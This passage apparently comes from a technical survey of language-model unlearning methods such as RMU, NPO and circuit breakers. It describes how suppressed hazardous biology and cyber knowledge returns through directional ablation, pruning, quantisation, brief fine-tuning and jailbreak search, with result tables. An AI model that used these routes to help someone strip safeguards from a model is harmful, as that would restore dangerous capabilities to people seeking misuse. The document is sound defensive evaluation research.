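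REPO is meant to fix a weakness of methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which also learn from pairs of good and bad answers but train only on output probabilities. DPO makes the good answer more likely than the bad one but can leave the bad answer's internal features in place. On GPT-2 Small, REPO reduced the average toxicity score on the unwanted examples to 0.096, compared with 0.151 for DPO and 0.153 for RMU. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues also report that REPO was the most resistant to relearning, to the removal of an unlearning direction and to adapted jailbreaks.

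The largest model tested was Gemma 2B, and GPT-2 dates from 2019, so it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models. Toxicity is also a style of writing, so a harmless counterpart is easy to supply, but it is much less clear what the harmless version of an activation would be for a fact about a pathogen. And even when the discriminator can no longer distinguish the two sets of activations, a larger network or a round of fine-tuning might still find a difference.

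## How can the disruption be cancelled without teaching the model anything?

RMU and circuit breakers both measure success by how far the activations on unwanted text have moved. Training can move an activation a long way by adding a large vector while leaving most of the old content in place. Anyone who finds that vector can subtract it and recover something close to the original model's activation.

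### A vector on top of the old content

Take a model whose activations hold only three numbers, and suppose that its original activation on some forget-set text is (2, 1, 0). Let RMU's direction *u* be (0, 0, 1) and its target length *c* be 10. The target is then (0, 0, 10), and the loss, which is the squared distance to the target, starts at

*2² + 1² + 10² = 105*

The missing length along *u* accounts for 100 of this and the old content for only 5, so adding length along *u* can reduce the loss far more than removing the old content. Suppose training moves the activation to (1.6, 0.8, 9). The loss is now 1.6² + 0.8² + 1² = 4.2, which is 96 per cent lower, and the training looks like a success. But if someone subtracts the component along *u*, the activation becomes (1.6, 0.8, 0), which has the same direction as the original and four-fifths of its length.

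The model fails even though the old content is still there, because the added vector is so large that rescaling shrinks the old content. Most current transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before the attention or MLP part receives it. Suppose that length is about 2.24, the length of the original activation (2, 1, 0). The next layer then receives (1.6, 0.8, 9) as roughly (0.39, 0.20, 2.19), with the old content at about a fifth of its original size. The subtraction leaves (1.6, 0.8, 0), which the same rescaling turns back into (2, 1, 0).

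If training had instead continued until the loss was zero, every hazardous text would give the same activation, (0, 0, 10). Subtracting the component along *u* would leave (0, 0, 0), with no information about the text to recover from the activation, though the weights of the other layers could still hold the facts. Real training ends somewhere between the two cases, and we can only find out where by experiment.

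The loss for circuit breakers depends on the cosine between the new activation and the old one. Adding a vector at right angles to the old activation lowers the cosine without removing any of the old content. For example, adding (0, 0, 10) to (2, 1, 0) gives (2, 1, 10). The dot product with the original is still 5, but the activation is now 10.25 long, so the cosine drops from 1 to about 0.22. An added vector of length 100 would lower it to 0.02. Adding a vector at right angles can't bring the cosine to exactly zero, so a perfect score requires training to cancel the old component, as in (0, 0, 10) or (1, −2, 10).

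Zou and colleagues saw activations grow much longer in their circuit-breaker models, which fits the idea that training partly takes the easier route. This evidence is indirect, and the main recovery experiments below did not include circuit breakers.

One variant of RMU, which Dang and colleagues call RSV, explicitly trains the model to add a random vector to the original activation. In the example, the target would be (2, 1, 10), and the loss could fall to zero with the old content unchanged.

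### What RMU adds to a real model

In 2024, Arditi and Chughtai spent a few days looking for such a vector in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released. On hazardous prompts, the unlearned model's activations began to differ sharply from the original model's at the start of layer 8, and suddenly became much longer there. Layer 8 takes the output of layer 7 as its input, and layer 7 is where RMU had applied its loss.

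They then estimated the added vector from the two models' activations on a handful of hazardous prompts, once for biology and once for cybersecurity. When they ablated both directions, the unlearned model wrote coherent text again and its activations moved most of the way back to the original ones. The usual measure of such a result is the share of the lost accuracy that returns:

*share recovered = (accuracy after ablation − unlearned accuracy) / (original accuracy − unlearned accuracy)*

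*Fantastic Directions and Where to Find Them* (duahaulaplanh, 2026) reports that Arditi and Chughtai recovered about 71 per cent of the gap in biology and 45 per cent in cybersecurity.

They took the remaining gap to mean that RMU also works at a deeper level. The repaired model's text was fluent but did not always agree with the original's, and it contradicted at least one fact the original had stated. They proposed that this happens because the training code changes the weights an MLP neuron writes with but not the weights it reads with. A neuron that used to fire on hazardous text and contribute something useful would still fire, but would write the added vector instead. Subtracting that vector would remove it from the residual stream without restoring the neuron's old contribution. Their first checks of this idea were inconclusive.

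One of RMU's developers replied that their paper had mostly considered models behind an API, and asked whether RMU should count as unlearning or as a sturdier kind of refusal. Another developer later pointed out that the original paper had reported that RMU was vulnerable to people who have the model's weights. This is a fair answer to the charge that they oversold the method, but it doesn't change the finding that most of the biology knowledge was still in the model.

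### A fuller set of tests

In 2024, Łucki and colleagues tested the same RMU model with several other recovery methods. They also trained two more versions of Zephyr-7B. One used a retain loss and NPO (negative preference optimisation), which makes the answers in the forget set less likely than they were in the original model. The other used DPO to teach the model to prefer a refusal to the right answer. The DPO version represents ordinary safety training, so comparing the three models shows whether unlearning is any harder to undo.

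The table gives their accuracies on the WMDP biology questions, in per cent. The original model scored 64.4.

| Recovery method | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading inner layers with the logit lens (best layer) | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Directional ablation, one direction per layer | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Pruning | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Adapted jailbreak search | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
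| Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |

Directional ablation fully restored the RMU model's biology score. Its MMLU score barely changed, from 57.1 to 57.3, so the gain did not come from a general improvement in the model. Łucki and colleagues report that Arditi and Chughtai reached a biology score of 54.2 with a single direction. The main difference is that Łucki and colleagues estimated a separate direction for every layer. For biology on Zephyr-7B, then, most of what had looked like deeper unlearning was probably disruption that a single direction could not capture.

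Ablating directions at only layers 5, 6 and 7, whose weights RMU changes, was enough for full recovery. Each of these layers may write a slightly different vector. With ablation at layer 7 alone, accuracy reached 56.7 per cent.

In one prompt that Łucki and colleagues examined, the unlearned model's layer 7 activations for all tokens after the first hazardous word fragment had cosine similarities above 0.8 with one another. The original model showed no such pattern, so a shared vector was dominating activations that should have differed from word to word. By the last layer the similarities had fallen to about 0.3, as later layers transformed the disturbance along with everything else.

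The logit lens found almost nothing in the RMU model, probably because RMU disrupts the activations so early. In the original model, the logit lens recovers correct answers from layer 19 onwards. RMU adds its vector twelve layers earlier, so the layers that would have computed the answer never receive a usable input. DPO leaves more of the answer visible inside the model. The logit lens alone would rank RMU as the most thorough of the three methods, but directional ablation reverses that order.

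Łucki and colleagues pruned the RMU model by setting only 0.9 per cent of its weights to zero, and its accuracy rose by 24 points. They pruned 2.0 per cent of the weights in the NPO model and 2.4 per cent in the DPO model.

The fine-tuning results support the same conclusion. Training on ten examples from the harmless retain set raised biology accuracy to 61.6 per cent for RMU, 57.0 for DPO and 52.7 for NPO, and lowered each model's MMLU score by less than two points. With 1,000 such examples, all three recovered completely. The five forget-set examples in the table are on topic, but they could hardly contain the answers to more than a small fraction of the test.

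NPO resisted best, and Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in it. But some of its resistance may come from general damage to the model, since NPO had already lowered MMLU from 58.1 to 52.1, and directional ablation lowered it further to 45.6. Fine-tuning on harmless examples eventually restored the NPO model too, so most of its knowledge was still there, hidden in a way that removing one direction per layer could not undo.

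Someone who steals or downloads an unlearned model may not have the original to compare it with. Łucki and colleagues also estimated the directions from the unlearned model alone, by comparing its activations on hazardous and harmless text. The RMU model's accuracy then reached 52.5 or 54.6 per cent, depending on the harmless text, and its MMLU score fell by three to five points. Keeping the original model secret would therefore make recovery less complete but wouldn't prevent it.

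On the cybersecurity questions, the original model scored 42.6 per cent and the RMU model 27.7. Directional ablation raised the RMU model's score to 41.6 and pruning to 41.8. Ablating every layer's direction in the NPO model reduced its MMLU score to chance. The cybersecurity results are noisier than the biology ones because the gap to recover is only about 15 points.

Prompts alone can also keep RMU's disruption from starting, but finding prompts that work seems to take a deliberate search. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tried simple rewordings on eight methods in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, and the scores of RMU and circuit breakers hardly changed.

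### Does the result hold on other models?

In March 2026, duahaulaplanh repeated the ablation on Gemma-2-2B. Ablating a single direction, the average of the biology and cybersecurity directions, recovered 74.2 per cent of the biology gap and 65.8 per cent of the cybersecurity gap. Ablating a random direction at right angles to it recovered nothing, so the recovery depends on which direction is ablated. Ablating the averaged direction in the original model barely changed its predictions, which suggests that the model made little use of that direction before unlearning.

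The unlearning had also damaged this small model more than it damaged Zephyr-7B. RMU lowered the small model's MMLU score from 49.7 to 43.4, and the ablation raised it to 47.3. Some of the recovery on WMDP may therefore come from regained general ability. But biology accuracy rose by about 25 points and MMLU by only four, so this can't be the main explanation.

duahaulaplanh found that the biology and cybersecurity directions had cosines above 0.8 at many layers, and concluded that RMU uses one mechanism for both topics. The similarity may be partly built in. If each topic had its own random target, two such targets would already have a cosine of about 0.75.

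A further analysis examined what the model builds the direction from, using a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into a larger number of features that people can often interpret. The features that contributed most in the unlearned model included one for words about infectious diseases, while those in the original model were generic ones for things like syntax and statistics. This fits Arditi and Chughtai's idea of neurons that still respond to the topic but now write something else. A model has to detect hazardous biology in order to disrupt itself on it, so this kind of unlearning depends on keeping some knowledge of the topic. The evidence comes from one small model, and the features' labels are only approximate.

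A quarter to a third of the gap did not return. duahaulaplanh calls this remainder deep unlearning, but defines it as whatever the one direction fails to explain, which would count any disturbance in a second direction as removed knowledge. Removing one more feature after the ablation raised both WMDP scores by another one to two points, which hints that some suppression was left. The full recovery on Zephyr-7B used separate directions for each layer, which the Gemma experiment did not try.

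A later replication compared six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The original model had scored 73.2 per cent on biology. Directional ablation raised RMU's score from 28.0 to 53.9 per cent, recovering 57 per cent of the gap, and raised a modified RMU's from 34.3 to 57.9 per cent. MMLU scores stayed flat, and ablating random directions again had no effect. Among the methods that train on outputs, a version trained to say it doesn't know recovered only 19 per cent of the gap. NPO's score rose by 64 per cent of the gap, but that model wrote incoherent text whatever the question, so the rise is little evidence of recovered knowledge.

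The same replication tested whether RMU was a form of refusal. Earlier research had found a single direction that controls refusal in many chat models. Ablating this direction in the modified RMU model cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 98 per cent to zero, but biology accuracy did not rise. In that model, at least, refusal and unlearning work through different directions.

It also checked whether the models' written reasoning supported their answers. Among the answers that changed after the ablation, only 40 to 47 per cent came with reasoning that supported the correct choice. The rest contradicted themselves or did not support the letter they had picked. For answers that had been correct all along, the share with supporting reasoning was still only 60 to 63 per cent, so the unlearned models had trouble explaining even these. Łucki and colleagues similarly found that their jailbreak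 search could restore fluent conversation while many of the answers were wrong. The recovered models would therefore be less useful to someone asking for an explanation than one would expect from their scores.

### A method that edits one matrix

LUNAR (LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection) retrains a single matrix in one MLP to move forget-set activations into a region where the model says it does not know the answer. Its developers reported that it withstood attacks by people with access to the weights, including one that reversed a direction.

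A later test on Llama-2-7B, with a forget set of invented legal contracts, found that LUNAR's change to the matrix was close to *rank one*. A change of this kind has the form

*ΔW = a bᵀ*

where *a* and *b* are vectors. For any input *x*, the output of the matrix then changes by (*b*·*x*)*a*. The input affects how large the change is, but the direction is always *a*. LUNAR has no loss term that calls for adding one fixed vector, yet its training arrived at almost exactly that.

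Ablating *a* restored every forgotten answer, but this used the original weights. A direction estimated from the unlearned model alone had a cosine of 0.988 with the true one and raised accuracy from about 5 to 45 per cent. This second result was fragile, because subtracting too much or too little of the direction gave garbled text or plausible wrong answers. The facts were narrow and artificial, and the test covered only the version of LUNAR that edits one layer. Spreading the edit over several layers might make it harder to find. Without tampering, the model still gave the forgotten answer at least once in 16 attempts for about 30 per cent of the questions. A test that samples one reply per question would miss most of these.

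### Recovery by compression

Subtracting a direction takes intent and some skill, but forgotten knowledge can also return through quantisation alone, a routine way to compress a model so that it runs with less memory. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested models that had been made to unlearn BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Models unlearned with some protection for utility kept 21 per cent of the target knowledge on average before the researchers rounded the weights to 4 bits, and 83 per cent afterwards.

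To quantise a weight *w* to *N* bits, one rounds it to the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

*Q(w) = Δ × round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹*

The maximum is over a group of weights that share a step. If the largest weight in the group is 0.8, the step at 4 bits is 0.1. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears. At 8 bits the step is 0.00625, so the two values round to different values. A move from 0.34 to 0.36 survives even at 4 bits, because 0.34 rounds to 0.3 and 0.36 rounds to 0.4. If the weights are spread evenly between rounding boundaries, a change of 0.02 has a one-in-five chance of surviving 4-bit rounding. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same explanation.

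Unlearning changes weights very little because developers want to protect the model's utility. Zhang and colleagues point out that three popular benchmarks use learning rates of at most 0.00001 for unlearning, while the learning rate for training Llama-3-8B peaked at 0.0003. A retain loss further limits how much the weights change. Rounding the weights can therefore make the unlearned model nearly identical to the original.

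Zhang and colleagues' main experiments test six methods, all of which train on outputs. They are gradient ascent, which directly lowers the probability of the forget-set text, and NPO, each used alone or with one of two retain losses. An appendix covers other methods. A later replication on TOFU, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared RMU with GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, and SimNPO, a relative of NPO. The scores below are the average probability that each model gives to the correct answer on the forget set. The model that had learned everything scored 0.992, and the one trained only on the retained authors scored 0.104.

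| Method | After unlearning | 8-bit | 4-bit | Smallest 20% of weights set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.067 | 0.083 | 0.649 | 0.963 |
| GradDiff | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.672 | 0.979 |
| SimNPO | 0.088 | 0.096 | 0.210 | 0.333 |

Neither operation uses any text from the forget set, and the model kept its utility throughout. The pruning removes the smallest weights regardless of their function, so it is cruder than the targeted pruning that Łucki and colleagues used, but it still almost completely reversed RMU.

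On average, SimNPO had changed the weights three to four times as much as RMU, which probably explains why it resisted rounding better. The average may understate RMU's changes if they were confined to a few layers. In all three methods, the weights that unlearning had changed most were more likely than chance to be among the model's smallest, about twice as likely for RMU and up to seven times for GradDiff. Pruning the smallest weights therefore removed much of the suppression. At 30 per cent pruning, SimNPO failed as well, with a probability of 0.935.

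*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) finds that the removal of WMDP knowledge, by methods including RMU, was much more stable under 4-bit rounding than the removal of specific texts. For NPO on the news and books benchmark, rounding raised a score for forgotten knowledge from 2.10 to 30.30. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its own method, which also pushes activations away from their original values, showed no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits on WMDP or the other datasets, though 4-bit rounding reduced utility somewhat. So the evidence that rounding undoes activation disruption comes mainly from TOFU, where the model had learned the facts through brief fine-tuning. For hazardous knowledge from pretraining, directional ablation is the better-supported way to recover what RMU has suppressed.

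Larger weight changes are more likely to survive rounding, but they can damage the rest of the model. Zhang and colleagues tried higher learning rates and updated only the modules that mattered most for the forget set. This reduced recovery, but the results depended heavily on the settings. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports a method that allows much less recovery at 4 bits and needs to perturb only about 0.1 per cent of the parameters. Its baselines are gradient ascent and NPO, so the result doesn't show whether the same approach would help RMU.

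Rounding also matters for the API setting that RMU's developers had in mind, because the provider may compress the model before serving it. If the provider tests only the uncompressed version, knowledge could return by accident and reach every user. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) includes 4-bit rounding as a standard check, alongside relearning, on 150 unlearned models, including several versions of RMU. The check needs no further training, so a provider can easily run it on the exact model it plans to release.

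## Why does brief fine-tuning bring the knowledge back?

Fine-tuning needs even less skill than directional ablation, because anyone with the weights can do it without knowing how the unlearning worked. RMU's developers tested fine-tuning against their own method in 2024 and reported that RMU does not prevent a model from relearning the hazardous knowledge. Later tests showed that relearning takes little training.

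RMU suppresses a whole topic with one added vector and leaves most of the weights that hold the facts unchanged. Fine-tuning can therefore restore the facts together, rather than one by one, by making the model less likely to detect the topic or by making it add a shorter vector.

In the earlier three-number example, unlearning changed the activation from (2, 1, 0) to (1.6, 0.8, 9). After rescaling, the next layer received the old content at about a fifth of its original size. Suppose fine-tuning reduces the added part from 9 to 1. After rescaling, the next layer then receives about (1.75, 0.87, 1.09), with the old content at almost nine-tenths of its original size.

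Fine-tuning also tends to make this change first. Suppose someone fine-tunes the model on 100 texts about the topic. The disturbance makes all 100 texts hard to predict, so each produces a weight change that shrinks the disturbance, and these changes add up because they point in the same direction. The weight changes that would teach the model each text's particular facts differ from text to text, so they barely accumulate.

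Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, found a pattern of this kind inside Llama-3.1-8B. They took the principal components of the activations on the forget set, which are the directions in which the activations vary most from one token to another. For each component *v*, they measured how much of the change from unlearning was reversed by relearning:

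*recovery ratio = (h_unlearned − h_relearned)·v / (h_unlearned − h_original)·v*

A ratio of 1 means full reversal. Unlearning had mostly moved the activations along the few largest components, and relearning often reversed more than 90 per cent of that movement, but much less of the movement along the small components. The main measurements used gradient ascent, but Xiao and colleagues report the same pattern for other unlearning losses.

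Training on unrelated text can also restore the knowledge, though it is less obvious why. Łucki and colleagues recovered most of an RMU model's biology score with ten harmless examples. The disruption may slightly affect harmless text too, so that training on such text also counteracts it. Or the model's recognition of the topic may depend on a delicate adjustment of a few weights, which almost any further training disturbs.

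### Recovering facts that the retraining left out

In 2024, Deeb and Roger applied their held-out relearning test to Llama-3-8B with four sets of facts. The first, *Years*, consists of questions about when major twentieth-century events took place. The second uses groups of MMLU subjects that share little information, and the third is their filtered version of WMDP. The fourth, *Random Birthdays*, pairs invented names with random birth years, which the model first had to learn by fine-tuning.

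The researchers compared RMU with two methods that train on outputs: GradDiff, and a method that trained the model on prose stating the wrong answers as facts. For the main results, they set each method's strength so that accuracy on the retained material fell by no more than 5 per cent of its original value.

RMU and GradDiff substantially lowered accuracy on the forgotten facts, and training on wrong answers lowered it less. After the model was retrained on four-fifths of the facts, accuracy on the remaining fifth returned close to its original level for all three sets that the model knew from pretraining, with a recovery rate of at least 88 per cent in every case.

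The 88 per cent figure is the unlearned model's accuracy divided by the original model's, and both accuracies include correct guesses, so it doesn't mean that 88 per cent of the lost facts returned. Each accuracy also has a sampling error of up to about 5.5 points. Even so, most of the knowledge had clearly survived.

The need to protect the model's other abilities doesn't explain why retraining recovers the knowledge. Deeb and Roger tested this by making the unlearning stronger. On *Years*, they pushed RMU until accuracy on the retained material fell to 25 per cent, and retraining still recovered much of the forgotten set. It often did so even when they left out the retain loss. Protecting utility may still explain why rounding the weights can undo unlearning.

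On the invented birthdays, however, GradDiff and training on wrong answers had recovery rates below 35 per cent, not far from what guessing would produce, while RMU's rate was still high. So the two output-based methods may have removed these recently learned facts, whereas RMU had hidden even these. The result comes from a single dataset, and Deeb and Roger suspect that changes from a short round of fine-tuning are superficial and easy to reverse.

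Deeb and Roger also checked that the test can detect hidden knowledge. They taught a model invented birthdays while keeping the second half of its layers frozen. They then froze the first half and unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the early layers. To make the task harder, they required the model to keep other birthdays of the same kind, so it had to hide particular people's birthdays rather than all of them. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the targeted birthdays to 35 per cent, and retraining quickly raised it to 83 per cent. The test might still miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, because retraining on some facts would then not restore the others.

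Xiao and colleagues ran the same kind of test in 2026 on Llama-3.1-8B. Besides RMU, they included MLP Breaking, which trains MLP outputs to be at right angles to their original values, much as circuit breakers do for the residual stream. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the held-out facts. The last column is the share of lost accuracy that returned.

| Method and facts | Original | Unlearned | Retrained on the other facts | Share regained |
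|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 90 |
| RMU, biology | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 62 |
| RMU, years | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 | 88 |
| MLP Breaking, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 27.3 | 55.8 | 94 |
| MLP Breaking, biology | 64.0 | 29.9 | 58.8 | 85 |
| MLP Breaking, years | 68.4 | 27.0 | 51.5 | 59 |

The two lowest shares have no obvious common cause. RMU lowered the biology model's MMLU score from 65.1 to 45.5, so general damage may have kept its score down after retraining. But MLP Breaking on the years lowered MMLU only to 60.8, so damage is a weaker explanation there. Either some of that knowledge was gone or the retraining was too weak to bring it back.

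### Eight methods and sixteen steps

In 2025, Che and colleagues made the broadest comparison of methods. They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn hazardous biology, then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning, pruning and disturbing the activations. The table shows WMDP biology accuracy in per cent for the best version of each method, first without an attack and then under whichever attack worked best.

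| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 |
| Circuit breakers | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 |
| GradDiff | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

Circuit breakers had the highest unlearning score of the eight methods, 0.96 out of 1, and the prompt attacks raised the model's accuracy by only two points. An evaluator who tested only with prompts would have ranked circuit breakers among the best methods, but tampering restored 40 of the 44 points of accuracy they had removed.

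Latent adversarial training teaches a model to behave properly while its activations are disturbed, but adding it to RMU evidently gave little protection against changes to the weights. Tampering raised accuracy by 32 points, compared with 31 for plain RMU, and the final score was higher.

Fine-tuning was especially effective. Che and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks all took 16 training steps or fewer. For every unlearning method that had kept the model useful, at least one of these attacks recovered more than 30 points. A single step recovered more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Only one of nine fine-tuning attacks gained more than ten points on TAR, the method that had badly damaged the model's utility.

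To test whether fine-tuning predicts what other attacks can do, Che and colleagues saved each method's model at several stages of training, which gave them 65 models including the public TAR model. They fine-tuned the models on biology papers in two ways, by changing all the weights and by training LoRA adapters. The better of the two did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then tried its own private attack, which most of the research team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models.

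Across models, the success of prompt attacks correlates more closely with the success of milder tampering, such as pruning or fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, than with the success of fine-tuning on biology papers. Adding tampering results to the prompt results modestly improved forecasts of the worst prompt attack, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83.

The attacks seem to exploit much the same weakness. Che and colleagues found that three underlying patterns accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the gains of all 11 attacks across the 65 models, which would be unlikely if each attack exploited a separate flaw. However, all 65 models came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and other models may behave differently.

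### Retests of RepNoise

Fine-tuning also brought the knowledge back in a model defended with RepNoise, which should have done better than RMU and circuit breakers because Rosati and colleagues designed it to resist fine-tuning. In 2024, Deeb and Roger retested RepNoise on a model its developers had supplied, applying their held-out test to its original forget set and searching a wider range of training settings than for the other methods. They recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the undefended model.

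In 2025 Che and colleagues trained their own RepNoise models to forget hazardous biology. Prompt attacks raised the best model's accuracy by only one point, but tampering raised it from 29 to 65 per cent. They also cite concurrent work which found that defences against tampering were easy to undo.

The original experiments mostly measured whether fine-tuning made a model write harmful replies, while the retests measured whether it brought back biology knowledge. A defence could prevent harmful replies and still leave that knowledge intact. But according to RepNoise's theory, activations on harmful text should carry no information about that text, so the facts should not have come back either. The retests suggest that RepNoise makes some fine-tuning runs fail without removing the knowledge those runs are meant to recover, so an attacker who can try many settings needs only one that works.

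### Relearning from harmless text

An attacker may not have any of the forgotten material. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied benign relearning, their term for restoring the knowledge by fine-tuning on loosely related text. They tested it on unlearning methods that train on the model's outputs, but not on RMU.

In one experiment, researchers used gradient ascent to make the small model Phi-1.5 forget ten of TOFU's invented authors. They chose one book by each author, removed every question that mentioned it, and fine-tuned the model on some of the remaining questions. They then tested whether the model could name the missing book. In another experiment, they taught Llama-2-7B a collection of Harry Potter texts and made it forget them. After they fine-tuned it on passages with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed, the model could name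 Hermione again. When the unlearning had been light, fine-tuning recovered the missing title or name more than 70 per cent of the time in both experiments.

Heavier unlearning made the names harder to recover, and more fine-tuning did not always help. On TOFU, success fell again after about 40 steps, perhaps because the model was learning the new text so closely that it lost what remained of the old. An evaluator who checks only the end of a long fine-tuning run may miss knowledge that came back earlier.

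Hu and colleagues also ran the experiment on WMDP, using general paragraphs based on public articles that did not answer the test questions. They removed the answer choices and had a language model score the replies. On one question, Zephyr-7B's score fell from 8 to 1 after gradient ascent and returned to 8 after fine-tuning on two articles. The score measures how relevant a reply is to the question, so it is better evidence that the model could discuss the topic again than that its facts were right.

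Fine-tuning on text from an unrelated field can also bring the knowledge back. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, the replication described earlier with six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, found that fine-tuning on school mathematics problems raised WMDP accuracy for five of them. For GradDiff, MMLU rose too, so its WMDP gain probably came from a general repair of the model. Xiao and colleagues also warn that ordinary fine-tuning for an unrelated task can undo unlearning by accident. A company that adapts an unlearned model for customer service might therefore restore the removed knowledge and have no reason to test for it.

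### When the damage lasts

Xu and colleagues investigated when forgetting becomes irreversible. They tested gradient ascent, NPO and training on random labels, with several variants, on two models of six and seven billion parameters. They varied the size of each update and the number of successive unlearning requests.

Unlearning from a single request with small steps was always largely reversible. Gradient ascent lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9 to about 60 per cent, and relearning brought it back to about 77. Even a model that looked completely ruined could recover. The table shows Yi-6B's accuracy, in per cent, on the forget and retain sets after gradient ascent. The larger step was six times the smaller one.

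| Unlearning | Forget set: unlearned → relearned | Retain set: unlearned → relearned |
|---|---|---|
| 100 requests, small steps | 9.1 → 80.0 | 6.2 → 65.0 |
| 6 requests, large steps | 36.3 → 70.5 | 36.1 → 58.7 |
| 100 requests, large steps | 0.0 → 2.1 | 0.0 → 1.8 |

Before relearning, the models in the first and last rows look similar, with single-digit accuracy on both sets, but only the model in the last row had permanently lost its abilities. Its main activation directions had rotated far from their original positions across many layers and did not return. In the reversible cases, these directions stayed close to their original positions or returned during relearning.

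Mathematical reasoning broke more easily. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 80.1 per cent on a test of school mathematics before unlearning. Six requests using gradient ascent with small steps reduced the score to zero, and relearning restored it fully. After 100 requests, relearning left the score at zero, although Yi-6B had recovered from the same number of requests with the same small steps. A chain of reasoning probably needs more parts of the model to work together than predicting the next word of an abstract or a piece of code does, though the two models also differ in other ways.

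Xu and colleagues explain the difference by how changes in several layers combine. Take two layers with weight matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂, ignore everything nonlinear between them, and let unlearning add *E*₁ and *E*₂. The change in the output is

*(W₂ + E₂)(W₁ + E₁) − W₂W₁ = E₂W₁ + W₂E₁ + E₂E₁*

If only one layer has changed, a single term is left, and training can cancel it by correcting that layer. When many layers have changed, the number of products grows quickly and the damage becomes harder to reverse. On this account, RMU should be easy to undo because it trains only three layers, but Xu and colleagues did not test RMU or any other form of activation disruption. Changing many layers also can't be enough by itself to prevent recovery, because RepNoise applies its noise loss at every layer and was still reversible in the retests.

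In every irreversible case in the main results, the model also lost much of what it should have kept, so none of these cases was successful unlearning. Xu and colleagues hope that measurements of the activations will guide future methods that cause lasting loss only in the forget set, but their experiments produced no example of this.

### Could the fine-tuning have taught the facts again?

A relearning score can be misleading when the new data contain the answers. Xu and colleagues report that a model unlearned with a version of NPO scored 83.8 per cent on the forget set after relearning, above its original 78.9. They suggest that unlearning had strengthened the features associated with those texts, but a simpler explanation is that the model had just been trained on the texts again. Hu and colleagues find a similar problem in earlier work by Lynch and colleagues, whose relearning data were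 the first three Harry Potter books, which directly answer some of the test questions.

The best control is to give the same fine-tuning to a model that never had the knowledge and compare how fast it and the unlearned model improve. Few researchers have such a model for facts from pretraining, because it requires a second pretraining run. Deeb and Roger could make the comparison for their invented birthdays, and a model that had never seen any of them reached at most 31.2 per cent on the held-out fifth, little better than guessing. They had no such model for WMDP or *Years*, so they relied on choosing facts that cannot be inferred from one another.

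Image classifiers take little compute to retrain from scratch, so one experiment could compare unlearned models with a model that had never seen the forgotten images. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone restored the unlearned models' accuracy on those images, including for a model unlearned with circuit breakers, while the model that had never seen them stayed at about 50 per cent. For language models, the most direct comparison of speed comes from tests of SGTM, a method that confines a topic to chosen weights during training. The knowledge came back much sooner after RMU than after SGTM.

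The other studies have no such model and depend on weaker safeguards. Łucki and colleagues used data almost unrelated to the test, and Hu and colleagues checked that their texts did not contain the answers. Che and colleagues' strongest attacks trained on biology papers, and the main safeguard there was that the training was brief. Re-teaching is unlikely to explain their single-step results, because one training step could hardly teach a model enough biology to gain 25 points. It is harder to rule out for the last few points gained over 16 steps.

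The same doubt applies to prompts, since a long enough prompt can contain the answer. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) uses the adversarial compression ratio, which divides the length of a text by the length of the shortest prompt found that makes the model produce it. A ratio above 1 means the model produces more text than it receives. On WMDP biology answers, the median for Zephyr-7B fell from 2.50 to 1.25 after RMU and to 1.58 after NPO. After RMU, a typical answer therefore needed a prompt about twice as long as before, but the model still supplied part of the text.

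Some attackers already have the forgotten documents and want a model that can use them. They care only about how much fine-tuning this takes, not whether it recovers the knowledge or re-teaches it. Deeb and Roger treat this as a separate threat, to be measured by the time or number of examples needed. Removing the facts from the weights would not stop these attackers, although it could make the training longer.

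## How do the methods that locate and ablate weights or neurons work?

Activation disruption leaves most of a model's weights unchanged, which is one reason fine-tuning can undo it. Methods that begin with localisation score parts of the model by how closely each seems tied to the unwanted material, then zero, shrink, project or rewrite the weights of the highest-scoring parts. If only those parts held the knowledge, fine-tuning would have nothing left to restore. But in *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted personal data in known weights and found that current methods target those weights very imprecisely.

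### Zeroing neurons that contribute to private text

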